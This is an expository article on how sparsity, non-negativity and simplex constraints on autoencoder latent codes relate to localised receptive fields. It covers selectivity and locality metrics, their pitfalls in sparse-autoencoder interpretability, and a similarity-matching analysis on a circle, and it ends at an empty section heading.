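# Do sparsity and simplex constraints on latent codes produce interpretable local receptive fields?

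## Latent codes, constraints and receptive fields

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its encoder turns the input into a list of numbers called the latent code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Without further constraints, many different codes work equally well, and a single number in the code usually means nothing to a person. Researchers who want readable codes therefore add constraints, most commonly sparsity, which allows only a few of the numbers to be nonzero for any one input. Another is the simplex constraint, which makes the numbers non-negative and sum to one, like the shares of a mixture. Networks with such constraints often develop units that each respond to one small region of the data, such as a range of compass headings, a corner of a simulated room or a day of the week. The inputs that excite a unit are called its receptive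 field, a term borrowed from neuroscientists, who have long known of brain cells that respond in this way.

### A code with three units

Suppose the inputs are points in the plane and the latent code has three entries, each the activity of one unit. Each unit has one vector in the decoder, called its atom, and the decoder outputs the sum of the atoms weighted by the activities. Suppose also that the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and that the encoder takes the dot product of the input with each atom and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). For the input (3, 1), the dot products are 3, 1 and −3, so the latent code is (3, 1, 0). The decoder then returns 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) + 0·(−1, 0) = (3, 1), which equals the input.

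In general, the encoder computes z = g(Wx + b) from an input x, where W and b are learned weights and offsets and g is a fixed non-linear function. The decoder returns x̂ = Dz, usually plus a constant vector, and the columns of D are the atoms. Training adjusts W, b, D and any constant vector to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The toy network uses the same vectors in its encoder and decoder, but real networks need not.

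### What each constraint forbids

Under non-negativity, zᵢ ≥ 0 for every unit i, a unit can add its atom to the reconstruction or contribute nothing, but it cannot subtract the atom. In the toy network, no non-negative code produces the point (0, −1), because none of the three atoms points downwards. Producing it requires a fourth unit with the atom (0, −1).

The l0 count, ‖z‖₀, is the number of entries that differ from zero. The constraint ‖z‖₀ ≤ k forbids more than k active units and puts no limit on how active those k may be. Since the count moves in whole steps, training by gradient descent has no slope to follow, and many networks use the l1 penalty instead. They add λ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute activities times a chosen price λ, to the training loss. Strictly speaking this forbids nothing; it only makes activity expensive. For the input (3, 1) the best toy code now minimises (3 −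 z₁)² + (1 − z₂)² + λ(z₁ + z₂), which lowers each activity by λ/2 until it reaches zero. At λ = 1 the code is (2.5, 0.5, 0). At λ = 2 it is (2, 0, 0): the weak unit has dropped out, as intended, but the strong one has lost a third of its activity along the way. (The penalty also needs a cap on the length of the atoms. Otherwise the network could halve every activity, double every atom and cut the charge at no loss of accuracy.)

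Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gave this shrinkage as one reason to replace the l1 penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest activities and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the toy code becomes (3, 0, 0), and the remaining activity is not shrunk. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies ReLU before TopK, so the code is non-negative and has at most k active units. Because k is the same for every input, TopK cannot raise this limit for more complicated inputs.

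The probability simplex is the set of codes with zᵢ ≥ 0 and Σzᵢ = 1. It rules out the all-zero code. It also prevents all the activities from rising together to signal a stronger input, because one unit can gain only what others lose. Reconstructions become weighted averages of the atoms, so they stay within the region that the atoms enclose. With the original three atoms, the point (3, 1) cannot be reconstructed. If the atoms are made four times longer, it can be, as 0.75·(4, 0) + 0.25·(0, 4). The atoms now act as landmarks, or points among the data, rather than as directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal distinction on this difference between concepts as directions and concepts as points. The simplex does not by itself require sparsity, since (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is a valid code.

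Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that several of these encoders map the vector Wx + b to the nearest point in an allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains all non-negative vectors, and for TopK, it contains the non-negative vectors with at most k active entries. For the simplex, the mapping is sparsemax, which turns (0.9, 0.6, 0) into (0.65, 0.35, 0) and (3, 1, −3) into (1, 0, 0). The number of active units can therefore vary from input to input, and only one is active when the largest value is far enough above the others.

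### Receptive fields and tuning curves

Hindupur and colleagues define the receptive field of a unit with activity fᵢ(x) as {x : fᵢ(x) > 0}, the set of inputs that activate the unit. In the toy network with plain ReLU, the first unit's receptive field is the entire right half of the plane. No input activates more than two of the three units, so this example shows that a code can be sparse without being local.

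A tuning curve describes the same unit along one variable. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define it for nerve cells as the average firing rate plotted against a stimulus parameter, such as the orientation of an edge or the position of an animal. For an artificial unit, activity replaces firing rate. If the toy inputs lie on a circle of radius one, at angle θ, the first unit's tuning curve is max(0, cos θ), which peaks at 0° and falls to zero at 90° on either side. Four of the cricket's wind-sensitive neurons have similar tuning curves, truncated cosines with peaks 90° apart, much as the toy network's units would with its fourth atom added.

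People usually name a unit after its peak, but the unit may encode other stimuli more precisely. Butts and Goldman explain that the tuning curve is flat near the peak, so neighbouring stimuli produce almost the same response, while on the flanks a small change of stimulus makes a large difference. In their calculations for the cricket neuron at its measured noise level, the best-encoded wind directions lay 67° to either side of the peak. The peak was encoded best only at three times that noise. A tuning curve also depends on the variable plotted, so a unit can look flat against temperature but sharply tuned against the day of the week.

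### Manifolds and their dimensions

The circle of angles is a simple example of a manifold, a smooth and usually curved set of low dimension on or near which data lie. Language models seem to contain many manifolds. These models turn each fragment of text into a vector of activations, which has 4,096 numbers in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Bhalla and colleagues gave this model 150 sentences of the form "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" and found that the resulting vectors lay along a line in order of temperature. Vectors for sentences about the days of the week lay on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues had already found the weekday circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out which day falls a given number of days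 after another.

A manifold has both an intrinsic dimension and an embedding dimension, which Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) explain using a ring in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*. The ring's intrinsic dimension is one, because a single angle fixes a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of flat space it takes up, which is two if the ring lies flat and three or more if it is warped. For a straight temperature line, both dimensions are one, and if the line bends, only the embedding dimension rises. Recordings from head-direction cells in mice trace out a ring so twisted that its embedding dimension far exceeds one. For an ideal shape, the embedding dimension is that of "the smallest flat space that fully contains the manifold", as the lecture notes *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and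 neural information processing* (2023) put it. For noisy recordings, researchers instead use the number of dimensions that hold a fixed share of the variance, often 80%. A latent code's decoder adds up straight atoms, so the number of atoms needed to span a manifold depends on its embedding dimension, even where one variable describes everything that changes.

The weekday circle may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the gaps between the days in Llama-3.1-8B and found little there. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved a weekday's vector by at most 6.3° around the circle, where neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing the vector halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. After the researchers subtracted the shift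 that the preceding words give to all seven days alike, the vectors from ordinary web text fell into seven clusters. The ordering of the days is real, but the circle looks more like seven separate states than a continuous path. A unit that responds to Tuesday alone may therefore simply detect one category, rather than cover one arc of a larger object.

### Two meanings of "local"

The phrase "localised receptive field" has two meanings in this literature, and much confusion comes from mixing them.

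In work on vision, a "local" receptive field is usually one confined to a patch of the image. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, use the term for neurons that respond to a contiguous region much smaller than the whole input. They study each unit's weights, one per pixel, and the unit is local if its large weights are adjacent. "Local" can also mean confined to a small region of the data manifold. Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, use it this way for neurons that respond to a small neighbourhood of stimulus space. Their leading example is the place cell of the rodent hippocampus, which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) uses the term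 in the same sense.

A unit can be local in its pixel weights without being local in the data it responds to, and vice versa. A detector for a vertical edge in the top left corner of a photograph has weights on only a few neighbouring pixels, but it responds to any picture with such an edge there, whether a portrait, a street or a bookshelf, and those pictures are scattered across the data. A unit that responds only to one person's face may use every pixel in the frame and still be active on only a tiny region of the data. The two kinds of locality coincide when position is what varies in the data. If every image shows one bright dot on a black screen, a unit whose weights cover a small patch also responds to a small range of dot positions.

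Tiling also has two meanings. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) report in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* that receptive fields "tile input space", meaning that the weight patterns of different units sit at different positions and together cover the image. Sengupta and colleagues use the term for units that together cover a data manifold. A result about one kind of tiling may not hold for the other. Only the manifold sense applies to a language model's activations, because the 4,096 numbers have no meaningful order and contain nothing like an image patch.

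### Sparse autoencoders and the linear representation hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies this approach to activation vectors recorded from another network, such as a language model. One hidden layer computes a sparse latent code, and a linear decoder reconstructs the vector from it. The code is usually far longer than the vector. For example, the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B had 32,768 or 65,536 hidden units for vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the TopK versions kept between 64 and 256 of those units active.

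Latent codes appeal to researchers in interpretability, the effort to understand what trained networks compute, because nobody has to say in advance which concepts to look for. Hindupur and colleagues list units from earlier work that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script, and units in vision models that respond to barbers and the shadows of dogs. If such units match the concepts that a model uses, researchers can change the model's behaviour by changing a unit's activity. It is far from certain that they match, and the case for it usually rests on an assumption about how networks store concepts.

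This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. As Engels and colleagues state it, the hypothesis is that each concept, or feature, lies along a one-dimensional line in activation space, and that an activation vector is a sparse sum of such features. A model can represent more concepts this way than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are present at once. This is known as superposition. An SAE, with its atoms and sparse code, is in effect an attempt to undo that sum. The weekday circle contradicts the first claim because it needs a plane. It doesn't contradict the second, because a model can add a point on a circle to other features just as well as a point on a line.

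*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples such as circular features refute the strong version. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can count as an exception. The survey proposes stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, at one place in one model and on one dataset. The choice of feature matters a great deal. In a network trained on records of Othello games, linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while readouts of whether the piece belonged to the player to move or the opponent reached 99%.

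They also ask researchers to say whether the model uses a feature or whether the feature can only be read out of the activations. In Gupta and colleagues' example, clock time shifts the weekday vectors slightly but systematically around the circle, but the model's prediction of the hour does not depend on that shift. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes storing features as directions from making them linearly readable by the next layer. Directions overlap in superposition, so storing features this way does not guarantee that the next layer can read them linearly.

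A unit that responds only when the temperature is between 60 and 70 degrees has a local receptive field. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the hypothesis, on which a temperature unit should grow more active as the day gets hotter. Local units raise three questions. Do the constraints on the latent code make them local, or would the data and the encoder have done so anyway? How can we measure locality consistently across networks? What does a local response show about the model under study, as opposed to the code fitted to it?

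## How selectivity and locality are measured

A unit is selective if it responds to few of the possible inputs, and local if the inputs it responds to lie close together. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the most familiar measures of tuning don't take distance into account. In a simple example, inputs fall equally often into eight bins along a line, numbered 1 to 8 from left to right, and three units respond with activity 1 or 0. The single-bin unit is active only in bin 3, the adjacent unit in bins 1 to 4, and the alternating unit in bins 1, 3, 5 and 7.

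### Sparseness and spatial information

The usual measure of sparseness comes from the theory of memory networks. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, calculated how many activity patterns such a network can store. The crucial quantity turned out to be a = ⟨r⟩²/⟨r²⟩, the squared mean firing rate divided by the mean squared rate. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, applied the same ratio to a single neuron and its rates r₁ to rₙ for n stimuli:

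a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)

For a neuron that is either on or off, a is the fraction of stimuli that turn it on. The single-bin unit has a mean activity of 1/8 and a mean squared activity of 1/8, so a = (1/8)²/(1/8) = 1/8. The adjacent and alternating units both have a = 1/2. The name is awkward because a low value means a sparse response, and a neuron that responds equally to every stimulus has the maximum value of 1.

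The designer of a sparse autoencoder sets the share of units that are active on each input, which doesn't determine how selective any particular unit is. It determines only the average share of inputs on which a unit is active. If a TopK encoder keeps 64 of 32,768 units active on every input, the average unit is active on 0.2% of inputs, but one unit may be active on half of them and another on none.

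Spatial information measures how much an observer learns about position from a cell's firing. Skaggs, McNaughton and colleagues, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Deciphering the Hippocampal Code*, treat the cell as a communication channel. The rat's position goes in, and over an interval too short for two spikes, either a spike or nothing comes out. From this they derive

I = ∫ λ(x) log₂(λ(x)/λ̄) p(x) dx

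in bits per second, where λ(x) is the firing rate at position x, p(x) is the probability density of finding the rat there, and λ̄ is the overall mean rate. Dividing by λ̄ gives bits per spike. A cell that fires steadily on one half of a platform and nowhere else conveys 1 bit per spike, and a cell confined to one quarter conveys 2. The formula works for any variable. One of their hippocampal cells conveyed 1.82 bits per spike about location, 0.37 about head direction and 0.02 about running speed.

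For an artificial unit, activity z replaces firing rate, and the information measure over bins becomes Σ pⱼ (zⱼ/z̄) log₂(zⱼ/z̄). The single-bin unit's activity in bin 3 is eight times its mean, which gives (1/8)·8·log₂8 = 3 bits. The adjacent and alternating units reach twice their mean in half of the bins, which gives (1/2)·2·log₂2 = 1 bit for each. With equally likely bins and on/off units, information equals log₂(1/a), so sparseness and information each determine the other. With graded activity, information falls below log₂(1/a). Neither score measures locality, because rearranging the bins leaves both unchanged.

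### F1 against a labelled concept

F1 measures how well a unit's receptive field matches a labelled concept. Precision (P) is the share of activating inputs that carry the label, and recall (R) is the share of labelled inputs that activate the unit. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Suppose the label "left half" covers bins 1 to 4. The adjacent unit then scores 1. The alternating unit has a precision and a recall of 1/2, so it scores 0.5. The single-bin unit has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/4, so it scores 0.4, the lowest of the three, even though it is the most selective.

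If the label is "odd-numbered bins" instead, the alternating unit scores 1 and the adjacent unit 0.5. A high F1 is therefore evidence of locality only if the labelled concept is local. A low F1 is also ambiguous, because the concept may be missing from the activations, in which case no unit could match it. To address this in vision models, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) relates a single unit's F1 to how much of the concept is linearly decodable.

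A close relative of F1 is intersection over union, the number of inputs in both sets divided by the number in either. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, prove that the two always rank candidate explanations in the same order. (They define precision and recall the other way round, because they treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity. F1 comes out the same.)

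### Receptive field spread and overlap

Bhalla and colleagues calculate a unit's receptive field spread on a manifold by taking the mean distance between pairs of points that activate the unit and dividing it by the mean distance between pairs of points from the whole manifold. They report the median over the units that respond to that manifold. A spread near 0 means that a unit fires on a tight cluster, and a spread near 1 means that its activating points are about as scattered as the whole manifold.

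If every input in the example sits at the centre of its bin and neighbouring centres are 1 apart, two inputs drawn at random from the whole line are 2.625 apart on average, counting a pair from the same bin as 0. Two inputs drawn from bins 1 to 4 are 1.25 apart on average, so the adjacent unit has a spread of 1.25/2.625 = 0.48. Two drawn from the odd bins are 2.5 apart on average, so the alternating unit has a spread of 2.5/2.625 = 0.95.

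| Unit | Active bins | Sparseness a | Information | F1 for "left half" | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-bin | 3 | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0.40 | 0 |
| Adjacent | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Alternating | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The adjacent and alternating units are equally selective, and only the adjacent unit is local.

One weakness of spread is that it counts two compact fields far apart as one diffuse field. A unit active in bins 1, 2, 7 and 8 has a spread of 1.24, higher than that of a unit active everywhere. (Bhalla and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but the definition allows higher values.) In sparse autoencoders trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, they found units with divided fields like this, which respond to the last digit of a year and so become active every ten years. A unit active in exactly one year out of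 ten would carry log₂10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about the year, but its spread along the calendar would be close to 1. Whether it counts as local depends on how distance is measured. In the model's activation space, where the years lie on a helix, the same unit could have a much lower spread if years with the same last digit sit side by side on neighbouring turns.

Overlap compares the receptive fields of two units, again as intersection over union. The adjacent and alternating units share bins 1 and 3 out of the six that activate either, so their overlap is 1/3. Low overlap shows that units respond to mostly different inputs, but not that each unit's receptive field is connected. For example, a unit active in bins 2, 4, 6 and 8 has no overlap with the alternating unit, and the two cover the whole line, but neither is local.

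In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) average the overlap across all pairs of fields in a network. This average can hide a lot of redundancy. If 100 units form 50 pairs, with identical fields within each pair and no overlap between pairs, only 50 of the 4,950 possible comparisons show any overlap. The average is then about 0.01, although every unit has an exact duplicate. Each unit's highest overlap with any other unit would be a better measure of whether one unit or several cover each region.

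### The activity threshold

Spread, F1 and overlap all require a threshold above which a unit counts as active. A threshold of zero works badly for a unit with background activity. If the single-bin unit also has an activity of 0.1 in the seven other bins, its receptive field becomes the whole line and its spread rises from 0 to 1. A threshold at 20% of its peak would bring the spread back to 0. Sparseness and information need no threshold, but background activity changes them too. The value of a rises from 0.125 to 0.34, and information falls from 3 bits to 0.87.

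Subtracting a neuron's spontaneous firing rate can greatly change its measured sparseness. Rolls and Tovee showed macaques 68 pictures while recording from neurons that responded mainly to faces. The average sparseness was 0.65 with raw firing rates and 0.33 after they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous rate. They preferred the raw figure because the next neuron receives the full rate, not the change from baseline, and because subtraction causes problems when a neuron's firing falls below its spontaneous rate.

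ReLU and TopK units have no such background, but weak activity is still a problem. Amil and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of a unit's peak for fields in a simulated arena and at 50% for fields among images. Bhalla and colleagues discard the weakest tenth of each unit's nonzero activities. Spreads or overlaps measured under such different rules are not comparable. The natural control is to repeat the measurement over a range of thresholds, as Amil and colleagues did for overlap, and to trust only differences that hold at every threshold.

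A second cut-off, on how often a unit fires, can distort the measurement more than the first. In their synthetic tests, Bhalla and colleagues compute spread only for units active on at least 10% of a manifold's points. This removes noise, but it also excludes the most local units. If 20 units divided a manifold evenly between them, each would be active on 5% of its points and none would be counted.

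### Top-activating examples

People usually interpret a unit by reading the inputs that activate it most. Suppose the alternating unit has an activity of 1 in bin 3 and 0.9 in bins 1, 5 and 7. The inputs that activate it most all come from bin 3, so anyone who reads only those will mistake it for the single-bin unit.

Explanations drawn from such examples tend to be too broad as well. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets and is tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A rater who sees only the three pictures that activate the unit will find that "pet" and "animal" fit equally well. Intersection over union also includes the pictures that leave the unit silent, so it gives "pet" a score of 1 and "animal" 0.5. They also tested 18 metrics on real units by adding the concept's label to random inputs until twice as many inputs carried it,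 which should lower any sensible score. Scores based only on activating inputs did not fall for any unit. The correlation between labels and activity fell for 99.9% of units when the inputs were sampled uniformly, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the strongest activations, a common shortcut. Five metrics, including F1, intersection over union and uniformly sampled correlation, passed both this test and a second one that removed half the labels.

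Weak activations often have a less definite meaning than strong ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic language model. A second model scored how well roughly 1,000 activating examples of each unit matched the unit's proposed meaning. Weaker activations matched less well, even though the units had been chosen for their clear interpretations. The paper does not present this as a serious problem, on the grounds that very weak activations probably carry little meaning. That may be right for steering a model, but a receptive field defined by all nonzero activations includes the weak ones.

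F1 treats all activity above the threshold alike, so it cannot distinguish medium from high activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) proposes a test that covers the whole range by sorting inputs into low, medium and high activity by quantile. A language model then ranks one example from each group using only the explanation. In a trial with 80 synthetic units, the false explanations swapped medium and high activity but left the set of activating inputs unchanged. The true explanation scored higher in all 80 cases on the ranking test, but in at most 22 on the yes/no scores.

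Activating examples also don't show which inputs fail to activate a unit. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling a unit's activating examples, then counted how many activated the unit. They tested a sparse autoencoder with about a million units, trained on Google's open model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 units with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for further real examples, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. The 82 units are only 6% of the group, but the group was an easy one because the researchers had already dropped about four-fifths of the units they sampled, either for activating too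 rarely or for failing on shortened versions of their own examples.

Sparsity itself is one known cause of such gaps. As Tian and colleagues explain, a unit for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a more specific unit already does, and one active unit incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. The resulting hole in the mathematics unit's receptive field reflects the penalty more than it reflects anything about mathematics. The control for a proposed meaning is to test it on held-out inputs, including those that activate the unit weakly or not at all.

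### Uneven sampling and chance

Spatial information depends on how often inputs fall in each bin. If half of all inputs fall in bin 3, the single-bin unit's score drops from 3 bits to 1, although its tuning curve is the same as before. F1 has a similar problem. Take a unit that responds to every input with a given concept and to 1% of the others. If half of the inputs contain the concept, its F1 is 0.995, and if one in a hundred does, it is 0.67. Amil and colleagues divide the activity in each bin by the number of images from that bin, which corrects the tuning curve, but the formula for information still weights each bin by its probability. Comparisons between networks therefore need the same test inputs, preferably spread evenly over the variable. (Uneven sampling during training is a different matter, because it can move the receptive fields themselves.)

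Too few samples make a unit look more selective than it is. A unit that has fired only once has all its activity in one bin, so it scores 3 bits regardless of what made it fire. Skaggs and colleagues guard against this by shifting the whole spike train in time relative to the rat's path, which breaks the link with position but keeps the cell's bursts and pauses. They repeat this 100 times and accept a cell as spatially tuned only if its information exceeds the mean of the shifted versions by more than 2.29 standard deviations. The unit that fired once fails this test because its shifted versions also score 3 bits.

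When inputs have no temporal order, researchers can randomly reassign activities to inputs, but they have to do so before averaging within bins. Permuting the eight bin averages doesn't change sparseness or information, so it can't serve as a control for either, though it is a good control for spread. Four bins chosen at random have an expected spread of 0.86, compared with 0.48 for the adjacent unit. But 5 of the 70 possible choices are runs of four neighbouring bins, so chance alone produces a spread this low about 7% of the time. This eight-bin example is therefore too small to establish locality for one unit.

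### Distances in a flattened picture

Images and activation vectors have too many dimensions to plot, so researchers often reduce the number of dimensions first. Amil and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to turn each image into 512 numbers. They reduced these to two with UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. They then used a clustering algorithm to group the images that strongly activated a unit, and treated the outline around each group as one of that unit's receptive fields.

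UMAP does not necessarily preserve areas or the distances between groups. It can split a continuous region or place unrelated groups side by side, and these distortions affect any overlap computed from areas in the picture. The outlines can also distort the overlap. If the clustering algorithm treats the alternating unit's four bins as one group, the outline runs from bin 1 to bin 7 and includes the silent bins between them. Its overlap with the unit for even-numbered bins is then 5/7 instead of the true value, 0. A smaller clustering radius would give 0. Amil and colleagues chose the radius by looking at the pictures, which is hard to avoid but makes the result depend partly on the researcher's judgment.

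Dividing the number of images that excite both units by the number that excite either gives a simple measure of overlap that doesn't require a plot. Spread can likewise be measured from distances between the images' original 512-number CLIP vectors. However, a field that is compact in CLIP's space need not be compact in the pixels or in the autoencoder's own activations. Straight-line distances can also mislead if the data lie on a rolled-up sheet, where two points on neighbouring layers are close in space but far apart along the sheet. A unit that responds to both can then pass as local.

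### Reporting only the best few units

Bhalla and colleagues plot tuning curves for the top ten units of each sparse autoencoder on the years manifold. These plots show that tuned units exist, but not how common they are, and with tens of thousands of candidates some will look tuned by chance. Suppose there are eight bins with one input each, and every unit responds to each input with probability 1/2. A unit then has a 1 in 256 chance of responding to exactly the four inputs in the left half, so about 128 of 32,768 units will have a perfect F1 for that half.

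To find units that look selective only by chance, researchers can choose the best units on one set of inputs and score them on held-out inputs. The scores of these units then fall to chance level. A unit that responds consistently to an arbitrary set of bins will still score well, even if training didn't produce its preference. To rule that out, researchers need to compare the trained network with a randomly initialised one, using the scores of all the units in both, not just the top ten.

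## Why non-negative codes respond to part of a manifold

The clearest explanation of why training produces local units comes from networks that learn by similarity matching. These networks learn to give similar inputs similar codes, rather than to reconstruct their input. When the codes cannot contain negative values, each unit tends to respond to one stretch of a manifold. A short calculation for inputs on a circle shows why.

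### Matching similarities

Suppose each input xᵢ, for i from 1 to n, has a latent code yᵢ. The similarity of two inputs is their inner product, and the inputs' Gram matrix D contains this value for every pair, so Dᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ. The codes' Gram matrix Q likewise has entries Qᵢⱼ = yᵢ·yⱼ. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2019) reviews networks whose codes minimise the sum of (Dᵢⱼ − Qᵢⱼ)² over all pairs of inputs.

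This objective alone does not determine what any single unit represents, because rotating all the codes together leaves Q unchanged. With fewer units than input dimensions, the best codes are the inputs projected onto their directions of greatest variance, and any rotation of these codes is equally good. With enough units to match D exactly, the codes are the inputs rotated, as Luther and Seung (2022) point out in *Kernel Similarity Matching with Hebbian Neural Networks*. For inputs (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, two units might have the tuning curves cos θ and sin θ, which vary around the whole circle.

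Non-negative activities remove most of this freedom. Opposite points on the circle have a similarity of −1, but two non-negative codes cannot have an inner product below zero, so zero is the closest match. An inner product of non-negative numbers is zero only if every term is zero, so if Qᵢⱼ = 0, no unit is active on both input i and input j, and no receptive field contains both. The same is not true of signed codes. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an inner product of zero, although both units are active on both inputs.

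Expanding the square in the objective gives a term −2ΣDᵢⱼQᵢⱼ, which rewards agreement between the two matrices. Simplified versions of the problem keep only this term and maximise ΣDᵢⱼQᵢⱼ, or Tr(DQ), under constraints that stop the codes from growing without limit.

### Four constraints from k-means

One such version comes from k-means, a standard method that divides data into K groups so as to minimise the squared distance from each point to the mean of its group. Let Qᵢⱼ be 1/m if inputs i and j share a group of m members, and 0 if they do not. Minimising the k-means cost is then the same as maximising Tr(DQ) over matrices of this form. All such matrices have four properties:

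- Q is positive semidefinite, which means that it is the Gram matrix of some set of codes, possibly with negative entries. No entry can then exceed the largest entry on the diagonal.
- Every entry of Q is non-negative.
- Every row of Q sums to one.
- The trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal, is K, because each group contributes m entries of 1/m.

Tepper, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2017), in *Clustering is semidefinitely not that hard*, keep these four properties as the only constraints and drop the requirement that Q describe a division into K groups. This gives a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve to the global optimum. Earlier researchers had used this program as a substitute for k-means on well-separated clusters. Tepper and colleagues found that when the data lie on curves or sheets, the solution follows the manifold instead of dividing it into groups. They call the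 method NOMAD, for non-negative manifold disentangling.

If every row of Q sums to one, maximising Tr(DQ) is equivalent to minimising ½ΣQᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², so the best Q puts its weight on pairs of inputs that are close together. The trace constraint rules out making each input similar only to itself, which would reduce the sum to zero but give a trace of n. With a trace of K, the average diagonal entry is K/n, so the remaining weight must go to pairs of different inputs, and the sum is smallest when those inputs are neighbours.

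### The circle without non-negativity

When the n inputs are spaced evenly around a circle of radius one, Dᵢⱼ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). Rotating the circle by one step leaves the problem unchanged, so if some Q is optimal, its rotated versions are too. Their average also satisfies all four constraints and has the same value of Tr(DQ). So there is an optimal Q whose entries depend only on the angle δ between two inputs, and we can write Qᵢⱼ = f(δ)/n.

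When n is large, the row-sum constraint requires f to average 1 around the circle, and the trace constraint requires f(0) = K. The score, which is the objective divided by n, is the average of f(δ) cos δ.

Any such f is a sum of cosines, f(δ) = 1 + a₁cos δ + a₂cos 2δ + …, and Q is positive semidefinite exactly when none of the coefficients is negative. Since f(0) = K, the coefficients add up to K − 1. Only a₁ affects the score, which equals a₁/2, because cosines of different frequencies average to zero when multiplied together. Without the non-negativity constraint, the best choice is to spend the whole budget on a₁:

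f(δ) = 1 + (K − 1) cos δ

Because cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ, three units are enough to produce this matrix. One unit is constant, and the other two have tuning curves proportional to cos θ and sin θ. Raising K makes the sinusoids taller but not narrower. At K = 8 the score is 3.5, which is possible only because f falls to −6 for opposite points, where the cosine is also negative.

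### The circle with non-negativity

When f is non-negative, each row of Q is a probability distribution over the other inputs, and the score is the average cosine of the angle to an input drawn from that distribution. The score cannot exceed 1, and any weight on distant inputs lowers it. The trace fixes f(0) at K, and f cannot exceed f(0), so the weight cannot all collect at δ = 0.

The best conceivable row has f = K on an arc covering 1/K of the circle, centred on the input, and f = 0 elsewhere. For K = 8, the arc is 45° wide and the average cosine is sin(π/8)/(π/8), or about 0.974. This score is an upper bound that no code reaches, because this f has some negative cosine coefficients, which violates the first constraint.

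A simple local code comes close to the upper bound. Each of its many units has a constant activity on a 45° arc and no activity elsewhere, and the arcs' centres are evenly spaced around the circle. The similarity of two inputs is then proportional to the number of arcs that contain both, so f falls linearly from 8 at δ = 0 to 0 at δ = 45°. The score is the average cosine of the angle between two points drawn independently from the same arc, which is the square of the upper bound, or about 0.950.

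No code that meets the constraints can therefore beat these box-shaped fields by more than 0.025, so the boxes are nearly optimal, though they may not be the best shape. Any equally good code must also be mostly local. If the average of cos δ is at least 0.950, the average of 1 − cos δ is at most 0.05. Since 1 − cos δ exceeds 0.5 for inputs more than 60° away, those inputs can hold at most a tenth of the weight.

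If all units have the same tuning curve, shifted to different positions, then the row sums and the trace together require ⟨r²⟩/⟨r⟩² = K. This ratio is the inverse of the Treves–Rolls sparseness a, so K = 8 fixes every unit's sparseness at 1/8. A unit active on two opposite 22.5° arcs of the circle has the same sparseness, and a code made of such units satisfies all four constraints, but its score is 0 because every unit responds identically to opposite points. The constraints therefore set how selective the units are, and the similarity objective makes each field a single piece.

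Non-negativity has little effect when K is small, and a non-negative code's units become local only when K is fairly large. For K up to 2, the function 1 + (K − 1) cos δ is never negative, so the sinusoidal solution stays optimal. At K = 1.5, non-negative units with the tuning curve 1 + cos θ achieve this optimum, and each is active everywhere except at a single point.

### The shape of the optimal fields

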